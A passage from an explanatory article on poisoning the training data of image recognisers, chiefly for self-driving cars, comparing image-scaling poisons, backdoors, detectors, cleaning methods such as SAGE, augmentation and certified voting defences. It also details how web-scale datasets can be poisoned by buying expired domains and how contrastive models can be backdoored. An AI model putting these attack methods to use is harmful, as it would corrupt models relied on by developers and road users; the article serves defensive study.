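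The false alarms matter because poisons are rare. If a set of 50,000 pictures contains 50 blended poisons, the histogram method would flag about 47 of them along with 500 clean pictures. Sorting the flagged pictures by eye would be tedious, and a 30 per cent blend is often hard to notice in pictures as small as CIFAR-10's. Deleting everything the detector flags would be simpler, and would remove about 1 per cent of the data.

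#### Looking for regular spacing

A scaling attack alters pixels at regular intervals, which creates peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum. Quiring, Müller and Rieck used these peaks to develop better detectors. For a picture that will shrink to 224 × 224, the peaks lie at multiples of 224 steps from the centre of the spectrum, so the defender knows where to look.

Kim and colleagues had also looked for peaks, but counted them wherever they occurred. Their check was right 98.9 per cent of the time in their own tests but no better than chance in the new ones. Ordinary pictures can also have peaks, for instance from the bars of a car's radiator grille.

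The new tests used ImageNet photographs, three image libraries and several scaling methods. Half of the test pictures were clean, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. "Peak spectrum" measures how strong the spectrum is at the expected places, and "peak distance" measures how far the strongest peaks are from those places. "Patch comparison" repairs the pixels that the scaling method reads and checks whether one small area changes unusually.

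| Detector | Whole picture replaced | 30% blend | Small black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Patch comparison | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
| Histogram | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
| Colour scattering | 55.9% | 60% or less | 51.6% |

The paper reports a best detection rate of 90 per cent for the black square, but that figure is accuracy, which includes the clean pictures. An accuracy of 90 per cent, with about 1 per cent of clean pictures flagged, means the detector caught roughly 81 per cent of the poisoned ones. By the same calculation, patch comparison caught only about 54 per cent. A multicoloured square was harder to detect than a black one.

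An attacker who knows about the peak detectors can weaken them substantially. Methods that compare pixels directly are harder to evade, so Quiring, Müller and Rieck recommend using both kinds together.

### Hidden poisons in street scenes and lane images

*TransCAB* (2022) extends the attack to object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing in a picture. In one example, the stored picture shows a person and a bicycle, both correctly boxed. After resizing, another person appears, who wears a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear and has no box. The detector therefore learns to treat people in that T-shirt as background.

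The researchers poisoned 20 of 14,041 training pictures at a time and tested the detector on 16 videos of people indoors and outdoors. Three well-chosen sets of poisons, which mostly showed the bear from the front and covered a variety of scenes, made the detector miss the wearer in 90 to 94 per cent of cases on average, compared with 59 per cent for one randomly chosen set. Accuracy on clean pictures was almost unchanged.

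The T-shirt came from a market, so someone could wear it without knowing about the attack. If a car used this detector, a pedestrian in that shirt would be an ordinary input that the detector might miss. The tests did not involve a car, and most people will never wear that shirt.

Kim and colleagues' detector did badly against these poisons, though it had worked almost perfectly when the hidden picture was unrelated to the visible one. In a test on 34 attack pictures and 34 clean ones, one of its three checks missed every attack. Another missed between 38 and 76 per cent of attacks at its original settings, depending on how it measured similarity. The third missed 29 per cent and wrongly rejected 56 per cent of the clean pictures. The attacker had made each visible picture by erasing the person in the T-shirt from the hidden one, so the two were nearly identical elsewhere.

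#### How well hidden were the lane poisons?

Han and colleagues hid entire roads in their lane attack. In one version, the stored picture shows a right-hand bend with the correct lane markings. After resizing, it shows a left-hand bend with the two traffic cones, but the annotation still describes a right-hand bend. They used 100 pictures of left-hand bends and 100 of right-hand bends to make the poisons for each direction of the attack. With the cones in view, the poisoned detectors' average error was between 21 and 35 degrees, about as large as with openly wrong annotations. Their error on clean pictures hardly changed.

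These poisons may have been easier to spot than the word "clean" suggests. The pictures were 1280 × 720 pixels, and the four detectors shrank them by factors of only 1.6 to 4 in each direction. In the earlier tests, human viewers missed hidden pictures mainly at factors above 5. They never missed them with Pillow's bilinear method, which one of the four detectors used. Two road scenes are more alike than a sheep and a wolf, which would help the attacker, but Han and colleagues report no test with human viewers.

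The small reduction in image size may also explain why a repair failed. Han and colleagues applied the median filter that had blocked every attack in the earlier tests, but the cones remained in the repaired picture. The filter relies on neighbouring pixels that the scaling method ignores, and when bicubic scaling shrinks an image by a factor of 4, it can use every pixel.

### Comparing the four attacks

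Poisoning and scaling attacks can produce the same wrong label, but the fault lies in a different place in each. The table compares them with the hidden poison and with a poisoned preprocessing network, such as the rain remover that turns red lights green.

| | Ordinary poisoning | Scaling attack on a finished system | Poison hidden by scaling | Poisoned preprocessing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
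| **What the attacker alters** | The recogniser's training pictures or labels | The picture to be recognised | Training pictures, so that they change when resized | The training pairs of the preprocessing network |
| **When** | Before or during training | Each time, while the system is in use | Before training | Before the preprocessing network's training |
| **What the attacker must know** | Little if the labels can be changed; often a similar network if not | The scaling method and output size | The same two things, or good guesses, plus whatever the underlying poisoning requires | What the network should change, and usually its design |
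| **Can the final input be ordinary?** | Yes, unless the attack needs an added trigger | No | Yes for a targeted attack; for a backdoor, only if the trigger occurs by chance | Yes, in the version without a trigger |
| **Does the effect last?** | Yes, in every copy of the model | No, each error needs another altered picture | Yes, even if the developer later changes the resizing method | Yes, while the preprocessing network is in use |
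| **What removes it** | Removing the poisons and retraining | Safe resizing, or rejecting pictures of the wrong size | Safe resizing before training; retraining afterwards | Replacing or cleanly retraining the preprocessing network |

A scaling attack on a trained system works on any network behind the same resizing step. A scaling attack that hides a poison is less general, because the network also has to learn from the poison, and some networks do so less readily. In *TransCAB*, poisons that succeeded 95 per cent of the time on one object detector succeeded 36 per cent of the time when used to train another with the same input size.

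### What an auditor should inspect

All the preprocessing attacks give an auditor reason to inspect the images the network receives as well as the stored files. Han and colleagues note that lane images are rarely inspected this way, because annotation firms check the raw images and the training program does the resizing. A developer could have that program save a sample of the images, with their labels, just before they enter the network. The sample would also include anything malicious augmentation code had added.

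An auditor needs a large random sample to find rare poisons. If 50 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, a sample of 500 has only about a 39 per cent chance of containing any of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 2,900 pictures, and the auditor still has to recognise the poison. Looking at the pictures after resizing removes the disguise, but a poison that was hard to see before the attacker disguised it will still be hard to see.

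The auditor should also view the exact pixel values that the network receives, because opening the original file in an ordinary image viewer may show a different picture. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) describes attacks on finished systems in which the same file gives a person and a model different pictures without any resizing. One attack uses transparency, which changes what a screen shows but which some models ignore. Another uses gain maps, extra data that changes how a photograph looks on a high-dynamic-range screen.

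#### Safe resizing works silently

Area scaling can stop a hidden poison before training because the network receives something close to the innocent picture, but it doesn't reveal that anyone tampered with the data. In Quiring and Rieck's set-up, bilinear scaling uses at most 4 of every 64 pixels, so averaging all 64 would dilute a 30 per cent blend to less than 2 per cent. Shafahi and colleagues found that their attack succeeded less often with fainter blends, so area scaling would probably defeat it.

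To expose the poison, the developer has to shrink the picture with the vulnerable method and look at the result, or run a detector. This is worth doing even if the training program already resizes safely. A carmaker that unknowingly neutralises a supplier's hidden poisons has no reason to stop buying from that supplier, and the next batch may contain poisons that don't depend on resizing.

Safe resizing also does not correct wrong labels. In the black-square experiment, it would remove most of the square, but the network would still train on a ship labelled "dog". The backdoor would probably fail, but up to 5 per cent of the training data would still be mislabelled.

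Changing the resizing method after training does not remove a backdoor that the network has already learned. If the network learned to respond to a black square, a real black square on a road sign will still be there after area scaling and will trigger the backdoor.

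## How well do defences work?

A targeted attack that changes one answer barely affects accuracy on a test set, so the usual check misses it. Backdoors are almost as hard to find this way. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested four kinds of trigger on three widely used networks. The choice of trigger greatly affected the attack success rate but had very little effect on the model's accuracy. A developer can inspect the training images instead, but people are bad at spotting poisoned images with correct labels.

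### What human inspectors miss

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. Each annotator checked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, including 100 poisons, and marked any that looked altered or wrongly labelled. The study covered 16 attacks and assigned three annotators to each.

The annotators caught 91.67 per cent of the poisons when the attacker had changed only the labels, about 89 per cent when the attacker had changed both label and picture, and less than 14 per cent when the attacker had changed only the picture. Marking a tenth of the images at random would have caught about 10 per cent. The annotators also marked 9.13 per cent of the clean images as poisoned. At those rates, an inspector who checks 1,000 images, including 100 poisons altered only in the picture, finds fewer than 14 of the poisons and wrongly rejects about 82 clean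 images.

The 86 per cent figure comes from only 15 of the 48 annotators, because only 5 of the 16 attacks left the labels unchanged. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, and people might do better on full-size road photographs.

### Cleaning the training data

Automatic cleaning methods remove suspicious images before training. They differ mainly in what the defender has to trust.

For each training image, Deep k-NN finds the *k* nearest images in feature space and removes the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. A poison labelled "frog" that lies among planes should therefore stand out. However, *k* has to be more than twice the number of poisons. If 50 poisons labelled "frog" surround a plane and *k* is 40, a poison's nearest neighbours could all be other poisons, so it would not be removed. If *k* is 101, at most 49 of the neighbours are poisons,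 so planes can make up the majority.

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons. It removed 799 of the 800 poisons and only 0.6 per cent of the clean images, and every attack failed. When Han and colleagues, who developed the cleaning method SAGE, tested the same method in 2026, it found an average of only 34 to 115 of 500 feature-collision poisons. Peri's poisons contained a blended copy of the target, whereas Han's could differ from the original picture by no more than 8 to 22 brightness levels. Many of Han's poisons therefore probably remained among images of their own class, where their labels look normal.

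A defence can stop most attacks even if it removes few of the poisons. Against Bullseye Polytope at the 8-level limit, deep k-NN removed only about 65 of 500 poisons, but the attack success rate fell from 100 to 20 per cent. Perhaps it removed the poisons that were closest to the target and contributed most to the attack.

Other methods look for outliers and don't rely on correct labels. Spectral signatures finds the direction in feature space along which the images of a class vary most, and removes the images that lie farthest along it. Activation clustering, the grouping method that failed on the poisoned rain remover, treats the smaller group in each class as poisoned. Both suit simple backdoors, where the poisoned images share a trigger.

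Neither spectral scores nor activation clustering is dependable against subtler poisons. Zeng and colleagues used spectral scores to pick the 100 least suspicious images from a class that contained feature-collision poisons. Of these, 87 per cent were clean, compared with the 90 per cent expected from a random choice. The SAGE team tested activation clustering on four backdoor attacks that used correctly labelled images. It cut the success rate of one attack from 91 to 4 per cent but left the other three at 89 to 94 per cent.

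A defender with a set of images believed to be clean can do much better, provided they really are clean. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that uses 100 clean examples and normally catches 99.95 per cent of the poisoned images in a simple backdoor attack. When one of the 100 examples was secretly poisoned, it caught 3.11 per cent. I-BAU, a method for removing backdoors from trained networks, used 1,000 clean images to cut the attack success rate on German traffic signs from 97.4 to 12.58 per cent. When 8 of the 1,000 images were poisoned, the rate fell only to 81.82 per cent.

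Zeng and colleagues' own program, Meta-Sift, looks for a clean subset of a poisoned dataset. It tries to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, because a network learns different things from poisoned and clean images. It selected entirely clean sets under a wide range of attacks. But it is designed to supply a small trusted set to other defences, not to find every poisoned image.

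### SAGE: starting from a few known poisons

SAGE, which Han and colleagues presented in 2026, compares every other training image with a few already known to be poisoned or clean. In the standard set-up, an expert has identified 2 poisoned images and 20 clean ones, two from each CIFAR-10 class.

It first needs a feature space in which similar pictures lie close together. Han and colleagues trained a feature extractor for this on CIFAR-100, a separate set of pictures in 100 classes. SAGE then gives each candidate image $i$ a score between 0 and 1:

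$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the candidate and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if that image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$ controls how much more the closest matches count than the others. SAGE removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and a candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to both known poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images. Its score is about 0.85, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisons is only 0.7, its score is about 0.42 and SAGE keeps it. Because there are ten times as many clean images as known poisons, a candidate has to be much more similar to the poisons than to the clean images for SAGE to remove it.

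This step requires no training on the 22 images, which are far too few to train a network. Training the extractor took about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images took 4 minutes.

#### Results

Han and colleagues tested the defence SAGE on CIFAR-10 against three attacks: feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. Each attack used 500 poisons and was tested at three limits on pixel changes. SAGE found at least 480 poisons on average in all nine settings. It discarded between 769 and 995 images, at most just under 2 per cent of the data, and 35 to 51 per cent of those were clean. After cleaning, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time.

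EPIC, which drops images with an unusual effect on training, also held gradient matching to 5 per cent at the 16-level limit, but it discarded about 20,000 images, compared with 897 for SAGE. Meta-Sift found at most 105 of the 500 poisons in any setting, though Han and colleagues used it to discard the 1,000 most suspicious images, which is not its purpose.

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 5 per cent is one successful attack, and a true rate above 10 per cent could still produce a result of zero.

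In the gradient-matching tests, Deep k-NN removed only about 205 of the 50,000 images at the 8-level limit, but accuracy fell from 94.9 to 89.7 per cent. Meta-Sift found only 24 of the 500 poisons, but attack success fell from 75 to 20 per cent. These effects are larger than such small removals should produce. Somewhat different training conditions in the defended trials may also have lowered accuracy and weakened the attack. SAGE's count of poisons found is more convincing because such differences would not affect it.

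SAGE did less well on TinyImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons and cut successful attacks from six trials in 20 to two. It also did less well against the four backdoors, reducing success rates of 90 to 94 per cent to between 13 and 46 per cent. FLARE, a rival defence, reduced success rates further on all four, but accuracy on clean images fell to around 50 per cent.

#### Where would the known poisons come from?

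SAGE can't start until someone has found a poisoned image. If 1 per cent of the training images are poisoned, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, an inspector who made no mistakes would have to check about 200 images on average to find two. If 0.1 per cent are poisoned, which is enough for some attacks, the inspector would have to check about 2,000.

Ordinary inspectors would struggle to find poisoned images. At the rates in Zeng and colleagues' study, if 1 per cent of images were poisoned, an annotator would have to check about 1,400 to find two poisoned ones, and would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. SAGE would then learn mostly from clean images mislabelled as poisoned. Han and colleagues assume that a forensic expert examines the images slowly and carefully, but they did not test how often such an expert would be right, or what happens if a poisoned image is verified as clean.

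The assumption is more reasonable after an incident. If a car has misread a particular sign, investigators know the target and the wrong answer, and can search the training images with that wrong label for ones unusually close to the target. A developer checking a new dataset before training knows neither, but could start with the images that are easiest to attack. A developer who has clean data can identify these in advance.

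SAGE's performance also depends on the clean examples it is given. When Han and colleagues chose them without balancing the classes, SAGE needed about five known poisons instead of two, and it removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. This is probably because its feature space also groups images by class, so if the known poisons are frogs and the clean examples include no frogs, every frog resembles a poison.

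An attacker who knows about SAGE could make the poisons less alike, so that a defender would learn little about the other 498 from two of them. Han and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

### Changing how the network learns

Some defences leave the poisoned data in place and change the training. The simplest is to train the finished network a little longer on trusted data. Truong and colleagues did this with a clean set a quarter the size of the poisoned one, and most of their backdoors almost disappeared without loss of accuracy. One network still classified almost 20 per cent of images with a black square the way the attacker wanted.

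Newer backdoors can survive fine-tuning defences. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a backdoor in a classifier of German traffic signs still succeeded 52 to 71 per cent of the time after the FST defence. At the lowest poison budget, 0.5 per cent, its success rate was more than 50 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack.

#### Mixing and cutting images

Augmentation, which largely undid the noise attack on traffic signs, can also weaken targeted poisoning. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested stronger methods than the usual flips and crops. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions, such as 70 per cent frog and 30 per cent truck. This makes it harder for the network to bend its decision boundary around a single picture.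 CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another, and cutout blanks a rectangle. MaxUp makes several altered copies of an image and trains on the one on which the network's error is largest.

One test used the gradient matching attack against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the images poisoned. A prepared attacker makes the poisons on a network trained with the same defence as the target.

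| Training method | Attack success, unprepared attacker | Attack success, prepared attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Noise added to each training step | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Two-image mixup comes close to the claim of no accuracy loss in the paper's title, but it still lets through 72 per cent of prepared attacks. MaxUp did best against a prepared attacker but lowered accuracy by six percentage points. For CutMix, a 75 per cent attack success rate is the safer figure to plan for, because an attacker can always use the ordinary poisons, although prepared ones seem to do worse.

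Against a simple backdoor, CutMix worked better because it often cuts up or covers the trigger. Borgnia and colleagues found that when every training image in the target class carried a small patch, CutMix lowered attack success from 100 to 36 per cent and raised clean accuracy from 85 to 94 per cent. Mixup made no difference. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports a larger drop with CutMix in a similar test, from 98.3 to 14.1 per cent.

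#### Generated 3D shapes

Augmentation can also spread the damage if the program that makes the new examples learns from poisoned ones. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) studied point clouds, the sets of 3D points that a lidar sensor produces. They poisoned objects by randomly deleting half their points and left the labels unchanged. They then trained a classifier either on these objects or on new shapes from a generative adversarial network (GAN) that had learned from them.

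With 40 per cent poisoning, the attack success rate was 5.8 per cent without the GAN and 17.6 per cent with it. These rates look small because Lazrag and colleagues divide the additional objects missed due to the attack by all 600 test objects, although only 300 belong to the attacked class. The additional misses amount to about 12 per cent of that class without the GAN and 35 per cent with it.

The paper is about self-driving vehicles, but its experiment used computer-designed shapes in two classes, not road scans. The GAN's shapes also seem to have replaced the real examples of the attacked class, while the other class kept its real ones. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to tell generated shapes from real ones, which would lower its accuracy on the attacked class in a test on real shapes. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that generated data is clean. It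 doesn't contradict the results for mixup and CutMix, because those methods alter existing pictures and don't learn what the poisons look like.

### Guarantees from voting

All the defences described so far could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proved a limit on what any attacker can do with a given number of poisons. Its method, DPA, splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each part, and classifies each input by a vote among the networks.

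The rule that assigns an image to a part depends only on that image. Levine and Feizi add up its pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder. An inserted poisoned image therefore lands in only one part and can change at most one vote. Training also has to be repeatable, so each network gets its images in a fixed order and starts from a fixed random seed.

Suppose 50 networks look at a photograph, and 31 vote "stop", 14 vote "speed limit" and 5 vote for other signs. The worst a poison can do is move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which shrinks the lead of 17 by 2. After eight poisons the vote is 23 to 22, and "stop" still wins. A ninth could reverse it. In general, the answer $c$ is safe against

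$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\,(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c])}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where $n_c$ is the number of votes for $c$. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ adds one vote to a rival that would win a tie, because DPA gives ties to the class with the lower number. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion and an insertion, since the new version may land in a different part. The same vote is therefore safe against eight new images but only four altered ones.

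The developer doesn't need the original clean data to use this guarantee. If the votes on a possibly poisoned set are 31 to 14, removing any eight images would not change the answer. So if the attacker inserted at most eight, clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong.

The guarantee does not depend on how the poisons look, so it also covers those hidden by an image-scaling attack. It covers backdoors too, provided that the trigger does not already fool networks trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). If it does, the attack is evasion and does not need the poisons.

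#### The price on German traffic signs

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on 39,209 training images of German signs in 43 classes. With 50 networks, the vote was right on 89.20 per cent of test images, and for at least half of the test images it was certain to stay right after up to 20 insertions or deletions in the training set. Each network was trained on only about 784 images, or 18 per class, and on its own was right 73.94 per cent of the time. The single network in the traffic-sign noise experiment, trained on all the clean data, reached 99.90 per cent. The designs differ, but a sign reader that misreads about one sign in nine is hard to recommend on safety grounds.

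Using more networks does not necessarily help. With 100 networks, each had about nine training images per class, accuracy fell to 55.90 per cent, and the guarantee for half of the test images shrank to 4 poisons.

Twenty poisons make up only 0.05 per cent of the training set. On CIFAR-10, DPA could protect half of the test images against nine poisons, while many attacks on that dataset use 500. An attack with more poisons than the guarantee allows may still fail, but the proof no longer rules out its success.

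Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, got slightly stronger guarantees than DPA by splitting the training data into smaller parts and using each part to train several networks. These networks often disagree even without poisoning, so a poison that reaches all of them usually has less effect than the worst case in DPA. The table gives the share of German test signs with a correct and guaranteed answer.

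| Images inserted or deleted | DPA, 50 networks | Finite Aggregation, 1,600 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.09% | 85.95% |
| 5 | 82.32% | 83.52% |
| 10 | 74.15% | 76.26% |
| 15 | 64.14% | 66.32% |
| 24 | 14.27% | 17.61% |

Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 89 per cent, but a gain of two percentage points is small when it requires training 32 times as many networks. A car would also have to run all of them on every camera frame. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) criticises voting defences in general for the same reason, since they can require thousands of models and far more data than a single classifier.

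*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting among the networks a developer already has. Each network chooses between the two leading classes, so networks that first voted for other classes also help decide the result. This gave stronger guarantees with either way of dividing the data.

#### When only the labels are in doubt

The guarantees are much stronger if the developer can trust the pictures but not the labels, as when a carmaker sends its own photographs to an outside labelling firm. All the networks can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled pictures, and only the labels have to be divided among them. With 400 networks, Levine and Feizi's version for this case classified 95.80 per cent of German signs correctly, and was guaranteed to withstand 176 changed labels on half of the test images.

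DPA's formula assumes that a single changed label can flip a network's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changes each network can withstand. If an attacker has to flip four networks and each flip takes 20 changed labels, the guarantee rises from 3 changes to 79. On CIFAR-10, ten networks with this calculation withstood up to 26.5 per cent more label changes than 1,000 networks without it. The exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks, and the paper uses a looser one for ordinary networks.

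For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues use a similar division to measure how vulnerable a training set is. Their tool finds the fewest label changes needed in each small part and adds them up. No attacker can succeed with fewer changes than this total.

All such guarantees may have an upper limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs *n* clean examples to classify an image correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisons in a training set of *N* images. If a sign takes 400 examples to learn, the German training set could withstand about 100 poisons, up to a constant factor that the conjecture doesn't specify. Networks that learn from fewer examples would withstand more poisons, which fits the much better results with shared features.

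Voting also protects only against poisons in the recognition networks' training data. If all 50 networks receive their pictures from the same poisoned rain remover, those pictures will show a green light where the real one is red, and all 50 could vote for green.

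## Could an attacker get poisoned data into a real system?

Almost every experiment so far began with the poisons already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker would get them there. They found that an outsider could do it for $60 if the model was trained on pictures from the web. Poisoning a car's vision system is probably harder, because the attacker usually needs access to a company's data, a supplier or a vehicle.

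### Buying expired web addresses

The largest image collections are too big and too legally awkward to distribute as files. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 408 million web addresses of pictures, each with a caption taken from the page where the picture appeared. Anyone training on it must download the pictures, perhaps years after the list came out. By then, some owners have let their domain names expire. Whoever buys one of those domains controls what later downloaders receive from it, while the captions in the list stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

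"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of each of ten datasets by buying expired domains for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. Older datasets are more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it for under $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses and some domains had expired in that time.

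The attack is only worthwhile if people still download the pictures on the lists. To check this, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged requests for those pictures. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90 per cent of the listed pictures on the domains they had bought. Even so, they found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered each request with an error message.

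They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. To make a model label one photograph of a stop sign "speed limit", for example, an attacker would buy domains that once hosted pictures with "speed limit" in their captions and put the stop-sign photograph at those pictures' addresses. With 1,000 poisoned pictures, or about one in 400,000, such attacks changed the model's answer on the chosen image 60 per cent of the time. That figure is rough because the researchers tested only ten wrong labels. The poisons didn't have to look clean, because nobody checks hundreds of millions of captions by eye.

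#### Three pictures in three million

Even fewer poisons can be enough in a smaller dataset. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked contrastive models, which learn from captioned pictures and have no fixed list of labels. One network maps pictures, and another maps captions, to points in the same feature space. Training moves matching pairs together and other pairs apart. To classify a photograph, the user writes a description for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the description whose point is nearest to the photograph's.

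The attacker adds the target photograph to the training set several times, each time with a different caption that mentions the wrong label. Varying the captions makes it easier for training to move the photograph's point, whereas if every copy had the same caption, training could move the caption's point instead. Removing duplicate pictures would not stop the attack, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

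With three poisons among 3 million pictures, the model gave the target the attacker's chosen label, one of 1,000 possible labels, 40 per cent of the time. With 15 poisons among 15 million, the rate was 20 per cent. Each rate comes from 32 trained models, so part of the difference could be chance. The models' general accuracy did not fall measurably. Planting a backdoor took more poisons, about 300 in 3 million for a 50 per cent success rate.

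These shares are much smaller than the 1 per cent common in the CIFAR-10 experiments. But here the attacker also writes the captions, and the model has already seen the target photograph during training, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on new pictures of the same sign.

#### Fixes and their limits

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes with almost any change to it. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

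The hash check is optional, and it rejects many harmless pictures. One collection from 2018 had 3.3 million pictures. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash. A looser "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes it. No hash can help if the poison was already online when the maintainers made the list.

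Datasets built from regular copies of a live website have a different weakness. Wikipedia saves copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before an article is copied, and the edit stays in the copy even if editors later remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could get into 6.5 per cent of the English articles, though limits on rapid editing would probably keep the real figure lower. This mainly threatens language models, but some image datasets also list pictures from Wikipedia.

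### Routes into a car's training data

Public driving datasets, such as those used in the lane and vanishing-rider experiments, usually come as complete files from their makers, so expired domains are not a problem. An attacker would have to add the poisons before publication or circulate an altered copy. A published hash would expose the altered copy only if people checked it. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of two face datasets that already had hashes, and only one script per dataset checked the hashes.

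A pretrained model can contain poisoning that the carmaker never sees. Carlini and Terzis put a new classifier on top of their poisoned image network and trained it on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The new classifier misclassified the target whenever the original model did. A carmaker that fine-tunes a public model on its own clean road images could inherit such an error, although retraining every layer might remove it. Driving systems that use vision-language models are the most obvious candidates for this, since these models are often built on networks trained on web pictures. But a source at a self-driving firm told the motoring site The Drive in February 2026 that no production car relied on a vision-language model alone.

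Labelling contractors have a more direct route. If a carmaker keeps its own copy of the pictures and takes back only the labels, the contractor can't slip in altered pixels. The contractor could still supply wrong labels, but human checkers are fairly good at finding those, and the carmaker could send a random sample to a second firm. A vendor that supplies both the pictures and the labels is a greater risk, because it can supply poisoned pictures whose labels look right.

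An insider may be able to attack a model without altering the training images. The attack taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes an attack on dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. Someone with access to the training program can make the model less accurate on chosen classes by manipulating which neurons are switched off. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal this attack, just as it would not reveal malicious augmentation code.

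Outsiders could try to poison the data that cars send back from the road by staging a scene and waiting for a car to film it, much as the billboard attack on traffic lights did in simulation. They don't control the label, though, and one junction contributes very little to a collection of millions of frames. Their odds are probably better if the developer is looking for rare scenes, because a strange arrangement of objects is then more likely to be selected. Gupta and Passerone also describe attackers who intercept and change the data while a company is collecting it.

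Outsiders can't easily judge how well carmakers screen all this material. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect the AI components to be proprietary, and argue that a proper audit would need a trusted third party with confidential access to the model. The driving-technology company Mobileye has publicly described some of its safeguards, but these operate while the car is driving. Ismail (2026) reports in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink* that Mobileye's system can decide whether to brake by a majority vote between camera, radar and lidar, and that it gives less weight to a new sign that other drivers have ignored.

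Checking a network's reading of a sign against other drivers' behaviour could also help against poisoning. If the network misread a permanent stop sign, records of human drivers stopping there would conflict with that reading. But neither this check nor the majority vote removes poisons from the training data.

### Has it happened?

In 2024, Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no poisoning incident involving a vehicle. They graded attacks on a four-step scale, from an algorithm tested on an unrelated task to an attack on a car in traffic. Of the poisoning attacks they listed, only the lane attack with traffic cones reached the third step, a test on a vehicle in a safe place.

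NIST's list of real poisoning attacks, published in 2025, contains no vehicles or image recognisers either. It has three cases:

- In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay through their conversations with it, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.
- At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.
- Attackers submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware, and made it misclassify that family.

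All three systems kept learning from material that strangers sent them. A car company that retrains on fleet data has a similar loop, but it is slower and leaves more chances to check incoming data.

To check whether anyone had already used the expired-domain trick, Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the smaller dataset they found one such domain, whose new owner answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could examine only a few thousand of the millions of domains with altered pictures.

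Attackers have targeted deployed image recognisers, but by evasion rather than poisoning. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. These methods are cheap and the attacker learns at once whether they have worked, which may be one reason criminals have preferred them to poisoning.

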